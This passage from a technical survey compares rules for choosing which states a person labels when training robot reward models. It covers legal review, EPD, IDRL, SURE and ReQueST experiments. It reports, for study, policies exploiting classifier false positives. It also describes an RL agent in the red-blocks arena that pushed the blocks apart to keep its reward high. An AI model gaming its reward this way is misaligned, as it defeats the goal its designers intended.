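Legal document review gave a different result. In a lawsuit, one side may have to find nearly all the relevant documents among hundreds of thousands, and lawyers must read whatever the software selects. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2014) simulated eight such reviews, four based on a public research exercise and four on actual legal matters. Both methods started with the same 1,000 documents from a keyword search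 and continued in batches of 1,000.

Under the highest-rated rule, the simulated reviewer labelled the 1,000 top-scoring documents, the program retrained, and the cycle repeated. Under the ambiguity rule, the reviewer labelled the documents with the least certain scores until training stopped, then read documents from the top of the final ranking. The table gives the number of documents, in thousands, that the reviewer had to read to find 75% of the relevant ones. The ideal stopping point is the one that was best in hindsight.

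| Review | Share relevant | Highest-rated rule | Ambiguity rule, ideal stopping point | Ambiguity rule, 2,000 training documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 0.34% | 6 | 7 | 237 |
| 202 | 1.31% | 11 | 12 | 34 |
| 203 | 0.25% | 6 | 6 | 43 |
| 207 | 1.22% | 11 | 13 | 55 |
| A | 0.36% | 11 | 12 | 210 |
| B | 1.52% | 8 | 10 | 119 |
| C | 0.48% | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 3.92% | 18 | 18 | 60 |

The highest-rated rule needed less reading than the most-doubtful rule in six reviews and tied in two. Its advantage is small when the most-doubtful rule stops at the ideal point, about 75,000 documents in total compared with 83,000. But a real review team wouldn't know the ideal point, and stopping too early could add a lot of reading.

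These results don't contradict those of Lewis and Gale, who wanted to train a classifier, while Cormack and Grossman wanted to find relevant documents. Cormack and Grossman give this explanation themselves, and they noticed informally that the ambiguity rule did better when training ended well before the review did.

*On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) compared ways of reviewing 804,414 news articles under different prices for a label. When every label cost the same, training on the most doubtful articles and then reading down the ranking cost about 10% more than labeling the highest-rated articles throughout. When training labels cost ten times as much as later ones, it cost 40% less. Most of that saving came from stopping the expensive training early, since a review that trained on the highest-rated articles and also stopped training early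 saved 36%.

The choice of rule mattered more when they grouped the topics by how common each one was. When training labels were expensive and the work stopped after training, the ambiguity rule cost about two and a half times as much as the highest-rated rule on rare, easy topics. It cost 46% less on common topics of medium difficulty, because the highest-rated rule was selecting relevant documents that taught the classifier little. A robot's successes are rare at the start of training and common by the end, so if the pattern carries over, the highest-rated rule should become less useful as the policy improves.

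*Assessing Expert System-Assisted Literature Reviews With a Case Study* (2019) describes a tool for finding scientific papers that uses the ambiguity rule until it has found a set number of relevant papers, then switches to the highest-rated rule. The opposite order seems more sensible for RAQ, because a false positive can mislead the policy early in training, and late queries under the highest-rated rule mostly confirm known successes.

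### How far the comparison with documents goes

In legal review, as in RAQ, the top of the ranking matters most. Cormack and Grossman point out that each classifier in their method is used only to choose the next batch, so its accuracy on other documents is irrelevant. A robot's classifier can likewise be wrong about many low-rated states without doing much harm. Positives are also rare in both settings, at least at first.

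But a lawyer has to read the relevant documents anyway, so labelling them adds no work. This accounts for part of the highest-rated rule's advantage. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated hiring committee that labels some CVs and then reads the rest in the order the software suggests. After 120 labels chosen by the ambiguity rule, the committee had to read 82% of the pile to find 95% of the suitable candidates, compared with 69% after random labels and 65% with no labels. The ambiguity rule's ranking was only slightly worse than the others. The extra work arose because just 22 of its 120 labels went to suitable candidates, and the committee still had to read nearly all the other suitable CVs. Nobody needs to look through a robot's successes, so asking about a doubtful state requires one answer from the person and no further reading.

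Another difference is that a review uses the classifier's scores only to decide what to read first, while a robot's reward depends on the size of every score, including those of half-finished attempts. An answer about the tilted mug could improve the scores of half-finished attempts, which the highest-rated rule largely neglects. The text experiments that compared the two rules also used hundreds or thousands of labels, while the Berkeley robots needed a few dozen answers, so a difference that shows up over hundreds of labels may not appear with the robots.

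Documents also don't change in response to their scores. A lawyer who reads an irrelevant document at the top of the list loses a few minutes, and the document then leaves the list. A robot can return to a false positive thousands of times because the classifier rates it highly, and can find new ones as the policy changes. That feedback is the main reason to prefer the highest-rated rule in RAQ, and none of the text experiments had it.

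## Which other selection rules have been tested?

The highest-rated and ambiguity rules use only a state's current score, not how the person's answer would change the robot's behavior. Several other rules estimate that change and select the query from the robot's recorded experience whose answer would improve the policy most. Two studies used these rules on real robots, but the detailed comparisons between rules all come from simulation.

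### Rating whole attempts

Some years before RAQ, Daniel, Viering and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt had people rate a robot's attempts with a number (*Active Reward Learning*, 2014). They preferred ratings to rankings because a ranking of two attempts conveys only one bit of information. They cite psychological experiments in which people judging along a single scale could convey 1.6 to 3.9 bits, enough to distinguish roughly 3 to 15 levels.

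Their program summarises each attempt as a short list of numbers, called the outcome o, such as the force on each fingertip at the end of a grasp. It then predicts the person's rating from the outcome with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every outcome a predicted rating μ(o) and a standard deviation σ(o), which measures the prediction's uncertainty. Outcomes close to rated ones get predictions similar to those ratings and a small σ. For outcomes far from any rated one, μ returns to a default value, here zero, and σ grows.

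Suppose σ is 500 before any ratings, and a person then rates one attempt 800. If the ratings contain no noise, an outcome with a similarity of 0.9 to the rated one gets μ = 720 and σ = 218, and an outcome with a similarity of 0.1 gets μ = 80 and σ = 497. Unlike RAQ's neural network, this model outputs a high uncertainty for unfamiliar outcomes.

The group borrowed four selection rules from Bayesian optimization, where they are called acquisition functions. In the formulas below, R* is the best rating so far, ξ is a small margin chosen by the user, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, φ is the normal density, and z = (μ(o) − R* − ξ)/σ(o).

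- Probability of improvement, Φ(z), is the chance that the outcome would beat the best rating by more than the margin.
- Expected improvement, (μ(o) − R* − ξ)Φ(z) + σ(o)φ(z), also counts how large the improvement would be.
- The upper confidence bound, μ(o) + cσ(o), is an optimistic guess at the rating. The weight c grows slowly with the number of ratings.
- Hedge keeps a running total for each of the other rules, made up of the predicted ratings of the outcomes it has chosen, and picks among the rules at random with a preference for high totals.

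An invented example shows how they differ. The best rating so far is 800, ξ is 0 and c is 5.

| Outcome | μ | σ | Probability of improvement | Expected improvement | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, slightly better than the best | 820 | 20 | 0.84 | 22 | 920 |
| B, good but unfamiliar | 780 | 200 | 0.46 | 70 | 1,780 |
| C, mediocre and very unfamiliar | 500 | 220 | 0.09 | 9 | 1,600 |

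Probability of improvement picks A, as would a rule that picks the highest-rated state. Expected improvement and the upper confidence bound pick B, and a rule based only on uncertainty would pick C.

Bayesian optimization can normally test any input. Here the program can choose only among outcomes the robot has already produced, because the movements needed to produce a given outcome are unknown. (ReQueST, a later method, constructs new states to ask about.) To limit the number of queries, the program requests a rating only if σ exceeds the estimated noise in the person's ratings by a factor λ, and it stops requesting ratings for the current round if the top-ranked outcome already has one.

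The group first compared the rules on a simulated arm with five joints, replacing the person with a program that returned the true reward plus noise. Final performance differed little between rules, but the number of queries differed a lot. The upper confidence bound required the most. With the recommended constants, five outcome features, ten ratings and a 10% error tolerance, c would be about 5, so unfamiliarity can easily outweigh a poor prediction. Probability of improvement required the fewest queries and ended with slightly lower rewards than the others. Raising λ from 1.3 to 1.5 halved the number of queries but moderately reduced performance.

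### Expected policy divergence

All four rules try to find the best outcome, and can go on refining the reward model after the policy has stopped improving. Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015), in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, proposed a rule that measures the effect of an answer on the policy itself. For each candidate outcome, the program does the following:

1. Update the policy with the current reward model, which gives a baseline policy.
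2. Suppose that the person gives the outcome a certain rating, and update the reward model with it.
3. Update the original policy again, this time with the new reward model.
4. Measure how far the resulting policy is from the baseline, and average this over the ratings the model considers likely.

The formula for this expected policy divergence, or EPD, is

EPD(o) = E[KL(policy with the answer ‖ policy without it)]

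where E is the average over possible ratings. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under the first policy of the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. It is zero when the policies are identical. If a policy divides its choices equally between two movements, a shift to 55% and 45% gives a divergence of 0.005, and a shift to 90% and 10% gives 0.37. The program queries the outcome with the largest EPD, provided it exceeds a threshold. To save computation it can try just two hypothetical ratings, μ + σ and μ − σ.

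On the five-joint arm, EPD reached about the same reward as probability of improvement with fewer queries. EPD stopped querying at around attempt 400, when the policy had settled, while probability of improvement kept making queries. Without restrictions on which past attempts a query could show, probability of improvement used nearly twice as many queries as before, though it reached its best performance sooner, and EPD's number of queries hardly changed. On a simulated pendulum, EPD did slightly better than probability of improvement with less than half as many queries.

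EPD has a serious weakness if the reward comes from an overconfident classifier. In the earlier example, the classifier rated the twisted arm 0.99 and the tilted mug 0.55. Suppose a "no" about the arm would change the policy by 2.0 and a "yes" would change nothing, while either answer about the mug would change it by 0.1. The classifier gives "no" a probability of only 0.01 for the arm, so the arm's EPD is 0.02, and the program selects the mug for labeling because its EPD is 0.1. Any rule that averages over the model's own predicted answers can miss a confident mistake like this. A Gaussian process reduces the danger because σ is large for unfamiliar outcomes, but it doesn't help if the outcome features leave out the relevant difference, such as when a good and a bad grasp produce the same fingertip forces.

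### The grasping and pendulum experiments

The grasping robot was a five-fingered hand on a seven-jointed arm, and it had to pick up a cardboard box of metal bars weighing 350 grams in total. The robot had no camera and no information about the object. The policy set the hand's 15 joints, and the reward model used only the fingertip forces. Each trial consisted of 150 attempts, in 10 rounds of 15. After a round, the program used probability of improvement, with λ = 3, to decide whether to request ratings. If it did, the robot repeated the chosen attempt so that the expert could watch and rate it between −1000 and 1000.

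The robot learned a good grasp in all three trials, with 6, 12 and 27 ratings, or 4%, 8% and 18% of the attempts. The third trial needed more because a joint in the thumb failed after about 80 attempts. The old grasp no longer worked, and the robot's new attempts had outcomes unlike the rated ones. This raised the model's uncertainty, which triggered more requests for ratings, and the robot found another way to hold the box. A fixed query schedule wouldn't have added requests in response to the fault.

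For comparison, the researchers wrote a reward by hand, based on a target total force across the fingers. In two of three trials, the robot learned to pick up the box reliably, and in the third it succeeded in 10 of the last 15 attempts. But it didn't keep the box in its original orientation, which it had learned to do from the expert's ratings. The researchers also reused the reward model from the first trial to teach the robot to grasp a wooden pestle, which it learned to do reliably in a single trial with no new ratings.

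The real pendulum was a one-metre pole weighing 10 kilograms. In the simulated version, the motor was too weak to lift the pole directly, so the robot had to swing it backwards first to build momentum. For the real pendulum, the outcome had two features, one for how close the tip came to upright over the attempt and one for the pole's energy. The second feature helped the model distinguish a useful backswing from a failed direct lift. The robot made 10 attempts per round, and the published learning curves cover about 150 attempts. With EPD choosing the queries, the robot learned the swing-up in all three trials after an average of about eight ratings. In one trial it learned to swing back twice before the final lift.

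These are small numbers of ratings, but neither experiment compared selection rules on the real robot. The grasping experiment used only probability of improvement, and the pendulum experiment used only EPD. The experts were the researchers themselves. The reward models had only a few well-chosen features to learn from, which is much easier than learning from camera images. In simulation, the group also tried predicting ratings directly from the arm's 100 control parameters instead of from chosen features, and the program hadn't found a good solution after 50 queries.

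### Marking the good and bad parts of an attempt

A single rating doesn't show which part of an attempt was good. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, Cui and Niekum (2018) let the person divide a trajectory into segments and label each one good or bad, so a few marks can label every step. In their simulated grid worlds, an eight-step trajectory needed two dividing points on average.

The labels apply to actions: "good" means the best available action in that state, and "bad" means any other. The program keeps a large sample of possible reward functions, weighted by how well each fits the labels so far. For each state s and action a, it estimates

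gain(s, a) = P(good) × D(good) + P(bad) × D(bad)

where D(good) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the program's beliefs about the reward after a "good" label and its beliefs now, and D(bad) is the same for a "bad" label. The probabilities come from the current beliefs, so this rule too gives little weight to an answer it considers unlikely. The gain of a trajectory is the sum over its steps, with each step counting for 0.9 times as much as the one before. The program doesn't assemble trajectories step by step to maximize this gain, because the result could be a robot moving back and forth for no visible reason. It takes candidates from policies that would be optimal under one of the sampled reward functions.

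The researchers tested labelling the states the classifier rates highly in 100 random 64-cell grid worlds for each level of complexity, and on a simulated task of placing an object near two others. One alternative used random trajectories. Another, active sampling, asked for a demonstration of the right action in each of the states where the program was least sure what to do. In the grid worlds, the new method did much better per round of questions than random trajectories, but it started behind active sampling and caught up slowly. It did better than both alternatives per unit of labelling effort.

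That advantage depends on how the experiment counted effort. It counted one dividing point as equal to one demonstrated action and left out the time spent watching the trajectory. A program that knew the true reward stood in for the person, so the experiment can't show whether people find the dividing points easy to place. Marking dividing points could still suit a success classifier, since a person who marks when a mug reaches the coaster and when it leaves has labelled every frame of the video.

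### Asking only about differences between policies

A program can learn a lot about the reward from an answer without learning anything about what to do. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has four moves to collect food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. Two routes could be the best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot only needs to ask about the apple and the corn to choose between them.

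Their method, information-directed reward learning or IDRL, applies the same idea in general. The program draws several plausible reward functions from its model and trains a candidate policy for each. With G(π) for the total reward of policy π, it then makes two choices:

- Pick the two policies whose difference G(π₁) − G(π₂) is most uncertain.
- Pick the query whose answer is expected to reduce that uncertainty the most.

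A policy's total reward is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by how often the policy visits that state. If two policies visit a state equally often, its reward doesn't affect the difference between their totals, however uncertain that reward is.

In one simulated test, a swimming robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 queries, the policy trained with IDRL fell short of the ideal total reward by 2.4, compared with 11.8 for random queries and 13.3 for a rule that reduced uncertainty about the reward everywhere. For a four-legged robot, the figures were 2.2, 15 and 17.2. IDRL found better policies even when its reward model was no more accurate overall. However, a run took about 40 hours instead of 2 to 3.

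Lindner and colleagues also criticise EPD because a query that changes the policy a lot doesn't necessarily help find the best one. In their grid worlds, IDRL did better than EPD. They couldn't include EPD in the corridor tests because updating the policy for every possible answer took too much computation. IDRL was less dependable with larger neural-network models. It did best on average over eight simulated tasks, but worse than random queries on a few, including HalfCheetah, in which a two-legged simulated robot learns to run. All of these experiments used simulated answers to the queries.

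### Which states are worth labelling?

In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) studied how to choose which states to label when a robot has already collected all its experience and someone can add rewards to only some of the states. They used the simplest form of the problem, in which the program learns no reward model and treats every unlabelled state as having a reward of zero. They compared choosing states at random, choosing frequently visited states, and a "guided" rule that increasingly favours states one step before the state with the highest estimated value.

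No rule did best in every world. In a world of two rooms joined by a doorway, where the highest possible return was 1, random selection led to a return of 0.7 with half the states labelled, while the guided rule and selection by visits each led to 0.2. The doorway is essential, but the recorded experience seldom passes through it. In a world with a cliff, random selection led to a return of about −1,236 with half the states labelled, while choosing states that the current policy visits led to −87.

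In small worlds, the researchers could also search for the best possible set of labels. These sets included states along good routes and, where movements had random effects, states from which the robot could get back to a good route. They also included traps early on. If unlabelled states count as zero, a trap with a negative reward looks harmless until someone labels it. This error is a milder version of a false positive, so the finding supports using some early queries on states that wrongly look attractive.

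### SURE: reachable and uncertain

Most success classifiers generalise from their labels to new states. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) added such a model to the problem of labelling a fixed dataset in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*. Their method, SURE (successor-guided uncertainty reduction), fits a reward model to the labelled states, uses it to fill in the missing rewards, and trains a policy on the result.

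The reward model is deliberately pessimistic. It describes each state and action by a list of features and measures its uncertainty σ by how well the labelled examples cover those features. In the simplest case, where every state has its own separate feature, a state with n labels has σ² = 1/(n + 1). The model then subtracts a multiple of σ from its predicted reward:

estimated reward = max(0, prediction − ασ)

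where α sets how cautious the model is. If the true reward is a linear function of the features, the estimate is, with high probability, nowhere above the true reward. There are then no false positives to exploit, which no ordinary success classifier can promise.

The researchers proved a limit on how much worse the learned policy can be than the best one:

shortfall ≤ data error + (2α/(1 − γ)) × √(average of σ² over the states the best policy visits)

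The discount factor γ is a number just below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The proof divides the shortfall into three parts. The first term covers the learning algorithm's possible failure to find the best policy for the estimated rewards, because the dataset doesn't cover every situation. The second covers the pessimistic model's undervaluing of the best policy, which is at most 2ασ at each step. The remaining part is the amount by which the model overvalues the learned policy. Pessimism makes that amount zero or less, so it adds no third term.

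New labels can reduce only σ, not the data error, because the dataset is fixed. The bound includes σ only at states the best policy visits, so an uncertain state in a dead end adds nothing to it.

Nobody knows in advance where the best policy goes, so SURE estimates it. The program takes the states and actions with the highest estimated values as temporary targets. For every unlabelled candidate, it then estimates how much the current policy, starting from there, would pass through states resembling the targets. This estimate uses successor features, which are the discounted sums of the features the policy is expected to encounter. The program converts the results into weights that add up to 1 and mixes in 10% of the distribution of the recorded data, in case the targets are wrong. The resulting weight ρ measures reachability, and the score is

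SURE score = ρ × σ²/(1 + σ²)

In this invented example, reachability alone picks the first state, uncertainty alone picks the second, and SURE picks the third.

| Candidate | ρ | σ² | SURE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the route to the goal, similar to labelled states | 0.0100 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| In a far corner, unlike any labelled state | 0.0005 | 1.00 | 0.0003 |
| Near the route, few similar labels | 0.0060 | 0.50 | 0.0020 |

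The SURE score is a simpler substitute for the exact reduction in weighted uncertainty, which takes more computation and falls faster as labels accumulate. With separate features, the exact reduction is ρ/((n + 1)(n + 2)), while the SURE score is ρ/(n + 2). The score worked as well as the exact reduction in small artificial problems that satisfied the theory's assumptions. In one with 48 states, both needed 12 labels to reach 95% of the return obtained with every label, while random selection needed 132.

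### What the comparison found

Zhang and colleagues then tested the rules on larger simulated tasks, where the program had to learn the features. The table shows what share of states needed labels under each rule to reach 80% and 95% of the return obtained with every state labeled, based on 50 runs. The large maze has about 4 million recorded steps, and HalfCheetah about 200,000.

| Rule | Large maze, 80% | Large maze, 95% | HalfCheetah, 80% | HalfCheetah, 95% |
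|---|---|---|---|---|
| SURE | 0.06% | 0.15% | 0.30% | 0.71% |
| IDRL | 0.40% | 0.64% | 2.20% | 6.18% |
| Reachability alone | 0.16% | 2.51% | 0.32% | 4.10% |
| Uncertainty alone | 2.12% | 2.79% | 0.31% | 2.49% |
| Guided rule | 2.42% | 3.28% | 0.31% | 6.64% |
| Random | 2.38% | 2.88% | 0.36% | 7.06% |

SURE needed the fewest labels in every column. Its advantage was large at 95%, but five of the six rules needed almost the same number to reach 80% on HalfCheetah.

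Which single factor works better depends on the task, because different parts of the problem are hard in each. In the maze, the only reward is at the goal, and most of the recorded steps are far from any useful route. A rule based on uncertainty selects states in unfamiliar corners, while one based on reachability mostly selects states along the corridors to the goal. HalfCheetah has no goal location. Its reward depends on running speed at every step, the state has 17 dimensions, and the recorded experience mixes good and bad running. Requiring a state to be on the way to a high-value state therefore rules out very little, so the main obstacle is an inaccurate reward model, and labeling uncertain states helps more.

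Even in the maze, the advantage of reachability depends on the stage of training. It needed about a thirteenth as many labels as uncertainty to reach 80%, but nearly as many to reach 95%, probably because it keeps choosing states around targets that the current model already rates highly. The researchers' maps of a maze fit this explanation. When the existing labels covered the maze well, the most useful new labels lay along the route to the goal, which reachability also prioritised. When the labels were all in one area, the most useful new ones lay in unexplored parts, and uncertainty was the better guide. In *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset*, Heo et al. (2026) warn of a similar problem. If a program chooses queries only by how well they match the current policy, the reward model can overfit to early feedback and overestimate rewards.

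IDRL needed the second-fewest labels to reach 95% in the maze, but only slightly fewer than random selection on HalfCheetah. It needed about six times as many labels as random selection to reach 80% on HalfCheetah. IDRL has to estimate the total rewards of whole policies, which is harder with more dimensions and few labels. The comparison isn't entirely fair to IDRL, because it was designed to gather new experience while asking for labels, and Zhang and colleagues had to adapt it to a fixed dataset. The guided rule performed about the same as random selection, probably because it looks only one step back from a valuable state.

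### How far these results apply to a success classifier

The labels in the SURE experiments came from existing datasets rather than from people. The researchers removed the true rewards and gave them back on request, so every label was an exact number. A person who answers "yes" or "no" provides less information and sometimes makes mistakes.

SURE was also tested with far more labels than the few dozen VICE-RAQ used per task. For the large maze, 0.15% is about 6,000 labels, and for HalfCheetah, 0.71% is about 1,400. SURE began each of these runs with 64 random labels and then chose 64 at a time, so a few dozen labels would have run out before it chose any. Smaller batches are possible, but the experiments on these larger tasks don't show how well the score works with so few labels.

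SURE's policy also learns from a fixed set of experience, so the experiments don't test how well the score works on the new false positives that a robot finds during training.

The results for reachability don't directly measure the highest-rated rule. Both rules use the current reward model to decide which states look promising, but the highest-rated rule selects those states for labelling, while reachability favours states that lead to them. When a mug is halfway to the coaster, the classifier may give a success probability of 0.30, so the highest-rated rule would skip that state. Reachability could rank it near the top because the current policy goes on from there to the coaster. If the state the model rates highest is a false positive, the highest-rated rule has a person label it, while reachability may spend its queries on the states leading to it.

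## Can a person label states the robot has never reached?

All the rules so far choose queries from states the robot has already recorded. In RAQ, a false positive can become a query only after the robot has reached it, and a robot has to break a glass before anyone can label the broken glass a failure. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed generating the states to be labelled inside a learned model of the environment. They call the method ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization. It works as follows:

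1. The robot acts without a person's guidance, for instance at random, and the program trains an environment model on the recorded steps. Given a state and an action, this model predicts the next state.
2. The program uses the environment model to generate hypothetical trajectories that should be informative to label.
3. A person labels every step of these trajectories as good, unsafe or neutral.
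4. The program retrains the reward model on all the labels so far. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the person is satisfied with the reward model's predictions.
5. Only then does the robot act on the reward model. It plans by simulating sequences of actions in the environment model and choosing the sequence with the highest total predicted reward.

In RAQ, the policy can exploit a mistake in the classifier until a person corrects it, whereas in ReQueST the robot doesn't use the reward model until the labelling is over. Step 1 can still be dangerous, because random actions may lead to unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues point out that one environment model can serve many later tasks, so step 1 need not be repeated for each, and that safe demonstrations and recordings of past failures could replace the random behaviour.

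The reward model is a group of four classifiers, trained on the same labels from different random starting weights. The program averages their probabilities and gives each class a fixed reward:

reward = P(good) × R(good) + P(unsafe) × R(unsafe) + P(neutral) × R(neutral)

In the navigation task below, the rewards are fixed at 1 for a good state, −10 for an unsafe state and 0 for a neutral state. A state with a 0.9 probability of being good and a 0.1 probability of being unsafe therefore gets 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, less than a neutral state.

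### How the program generates a trajectory

The program looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J is the score from a selection rule. The second term penalizes unrealistic trajectories, and the constant λ sets the weight of that penalty. The environment model gives each trajectory a probability p(τ), which is the probability of its first state multiplied by the probability of each later state given the state and action before it.

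Suppose an ordinary trajectory has J = 5 and log p = −10, and a bizarre one has J = 9 and log p = −60. With λ = 0, the program picks the bizarre one. With λ = 0.2, the scores are 3 and −3, and it picks the ordinary one. If λ is too low, the person may see clips that make no sense or that the robot could never produce. If it is too high, the program only generates behaviour much like what it has already recorded.

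The search uses gradient ascent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the trajectory's states and actions to raise the total. When the states are images, the program adjusts a short numerical code for each image, and a decoder network turns the code back into an image. This takes less computation than adjusting pixels and keeps the images more realistic.

In Car Racing, a video game that shows a car and a road from above, even a high λ gave incomprehensible clips. The researchers therefore started each clip from a real recorded image. In the version that worked best, which they call λ = ∞, the program chose only the actions, and the environment model supplied every later image. On a test with handwritten digits, an intermediate λ worked best.

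### The four selection rules

Ideally, J would be the value of information, meaning how much better the deployed robot would perform with the label. Calculating that would require knowing where the robot will be deployed and what the best policy would be after each possible answer. ReQueST instead uses four simpler rules and generates one trajectory per rule in each round.

- **Highest predicted reward.** J is the sum of the predicted rewards. This rule is meant to find false positives.
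- **Lowest predicted reward.** J is minus that sum. The person sees what the model predicts to be unsafe and can confirm or correct it, which adds examples of unsafe states that would otherwise be rare.
- **Disagreement.** J is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each classifier's probabilities and the group's average. This is a version of the ambiguity rule.
- **Novelty.** J is higher the further the trajectory's states are from those already labelled, whatever their predicted reward.

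The first rule resembles RAQ's highest-rated rule but searches everything the environment model can generate, so it can find a false positive before any policy does.

Disagreement differs from the entropy that the RAQ researchers tried. With two classifiers and two classes, good and not good, the disagreement is 0.64 if one classifier gives a state a 0.99 probability of being good and the other gives it 0.01. If both give it 0.5, the disagreement is zero, although the entropy is at its maximum. Disagreement is also zero if both give the state 0.99, so this rule does not favor a false positive that all the classifiers accept with high confidence.

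### Correcting a false positive in advance

The highest-reward rule works as intended in the navigation task. A simulated robot moves around a square map, with a goal region towards the lower left and a trap towards the upper right. It starts in the lower left corner, at (0, 0), during training, but in the test it starts in the opposite corner, at (1, 1), so the trap lies between it and the goal. The labels come from a program that knows where the two regions are.

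The reward model starts with a few labelled demonstrations, which contain neutral states on the way from the lower left corner to the goal and some good states at the goal. They include no states past the goal. The classifiers learn that states further up and to the right are better and extend this pattern past the goal, so the first highest-reward queries are in the upper right corner of the map. The simulated user labels them neutral.

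After a few more rounds, the highest-reward queries cluster inside the goal and the lowest-reward ones inside the trap. The disagreement queries cluster around the edges of both regions, and the novelty queries move to the corners. The labels removed the false positive in the upper right corner before any robot acted on it.

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that use labels on real experience from the training environment. The robot moves at random in one and follows the current reward model in the other. The second method is similar to RAQ, except that the simulated user labels whole trajectories instead of just the highest-rated state. They ran each method with three random seeds.

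With ReQueST, the reward model came to mistake few neutral or unsafe states for good ones. It also recognised all the unsafe states in the test data, and the deployed robot never entered the trap. With the other two methods, the model recognised none of the unsafe states, and about 75% of the robots' attempts ended in the trap. A chart in Leike and Reddy (2019), *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, a blog post about the work, shows ReQueST's success rate at reaching the goal varying between about 0.6 and 0.8, while the other methods' rates stayed at zero.

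The comparison methods failed because a robot that starts beside the goal doesn't need to go past it. Their reward models kept the false positive beyond the goal, which did harm only when the robot started somewhere other than the lower left. Whether a classifier error is harmless therefore depends on both the policy and where someone later uses the robot.

The navigation task is also an easy test of the general idea. The researchers used a hand-written environment model rather than a learned one, removed the realism penalty by setting λ to zero, and limited each trajectory to one step. That step could end anywhere on the map, although the real robot could move only 0.01 units at a time, so the program could in effect request a label for any point.

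### When hypothetical states are worth the trouble

In the navigation and digit tasks, ReQueST did no better than labelling real experience, and sometimes did worse, when the robot started in the same place in training and testing. This is expected, because labels for a trap the robot will never go near don't help it.

Car Racing is an exception, because ReQueST did clearly better there even though the training and test environments were the same. Its peak reward was about 1,700 in the blog post's chart, against less than 1,000 for the other methods. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to the real trajectories, which were too similar and seldom showed the car off the road. So hypothetical states can help without a change of environment if the robot's own experience leaves out something important.

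The environment model alone doesn't explain the results. The researchers also tried labelling random samples from the model, without the four rules. ReQueST did much better than this in Car Racing and learned faster in the other two tasks.

### Does the ablation count against the highest-rated rule?

Reddy and colleagues ran an ablation study, removing one of the four selection rules at a time and keeping the other three, to see how much each rule contributed.

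| Task | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Accuracy on states spread evenly over the map | Removing disagreement queries hurt, and removing any other rule did not |
| Car Racing | True reward collected by the deployed agent | Removing lowest-reward queries hurt most |
| Handwritten digits | Fit to the true labels of new digits | Removing disagreement queries hurt, and removing novelty queries hurt at first but later helped |

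The digit task has no reward to maximise, so it used only disagreement and novelty. The novelty queries there became repetitive.

Removing the query rule closest to RAQ's didn't reduce accuracy in the navigation task. This is weaker evidence against RAQ than it seems, because the accuracy measure gives every part of the map equal weight. Correcting a false positive that covers 1% of the map can raise accuracy by only one percentage point, even if the robot would otherwise have gone straight there. Disagreement queries suit this measure well because they fall around the edges of the goal and the trap, where most of the remaining mistakes probably are. The researchers didn't report how removing the highest-reward queries changed the false-positive rate or the deployed robot's behaviour in this task.

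The other rules could also have made up for the missing one. Novelty queries move to the corners of the map, where the first false positive was. In two dimensions, a few such queries cover most of what there is to find. Camera images vary in far more ways, so novelty queries could run for a very long time without reaching a particular odd arm position that the classifier rates as a success.

RAQ also uses its queries for a different purpose, to correct a classifier while the policy is training on it. A ReQueST user prepares a reward model for a robot that hasn't started yet, possibly in a place that nobody has described to the program, so broad accuracy is a sensible aim.

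So the ablation doesn't contradict the argument for the highest-rated rule in RAQ, but it does suggest using a few spare queries on states where several classifiers disagree. The Car Racing result suggests labelling some confident failures as well, though this is less relevant to RAQ because its robot fails all the time in training and its user can supply failures at the start.

### Human contractors in a 3D world

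*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST in a world that is much harder to model, and with paid contractors, who, unlike a simulated user, can misread a picture. The agent sees a simulated arena in first person and must collect three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version, the agent can fall off the edge of the arena. In another, it must not touch two red blocks, because the distance between them determines the reward that an ordinary learning program would receive.

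Most of the human work went into the environment model. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena, 160 person-hours in total, with instructions to avoid the unsafe parts. They produced about 15,000 trajectories. Labelling then took place in two rounds:

- In the first, one contractor labelled 500 clips of random behaviour from the environment model, which took 8 person-hours.
- In the second, one contractor labelled 200 clips, which took 2 person-hours. The program had optimised 100 of them for high predicted reward and 100 for low predicted reward.

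Rahtz and colleagues also say that one clip takes about 90 seconds, which would total 17.5 hours, so labelling may take longer than the two figures suggest.

The contractors drew a reward sketch for each 50-frame clip instead of answering "yes" or "no". The sketch was a curve between −1 and 1 showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. They were supposed to make it rise as the agent approached an apple and drop to −1 as soon as the agent came too close to the edge or a block.

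In the arena with the edge, the ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent moving at random ate about one and fell off in roughly half of its attempts. A standard reinforcement learning program, trained on the true reward, learned to eat all three, but fell off more than 900 times in training even in the best case. ReQueST's total number of unsafe events was between 3 and 20 times lower, and those in training all happened because contractors made mistakes while exploring. In the arena with the blocks, only the ReQueST agent could do the task. The standard program learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward high.

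The researchers never tested an agent trained on the first round of labels alone, so it is unknown how much the second round contributed. The closest evidence is a test with smaller sets of sketches, in which the number of apples eaten stopped rising after about 250 sketches. But those sets mixed sketches from both rounds, and the agent could easily have become safer without eating more apples. The study therefore shows that people can label clips optimised for high predicted reward, but not that those clips are better to label than random ones.

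### Why three simple labels did badly

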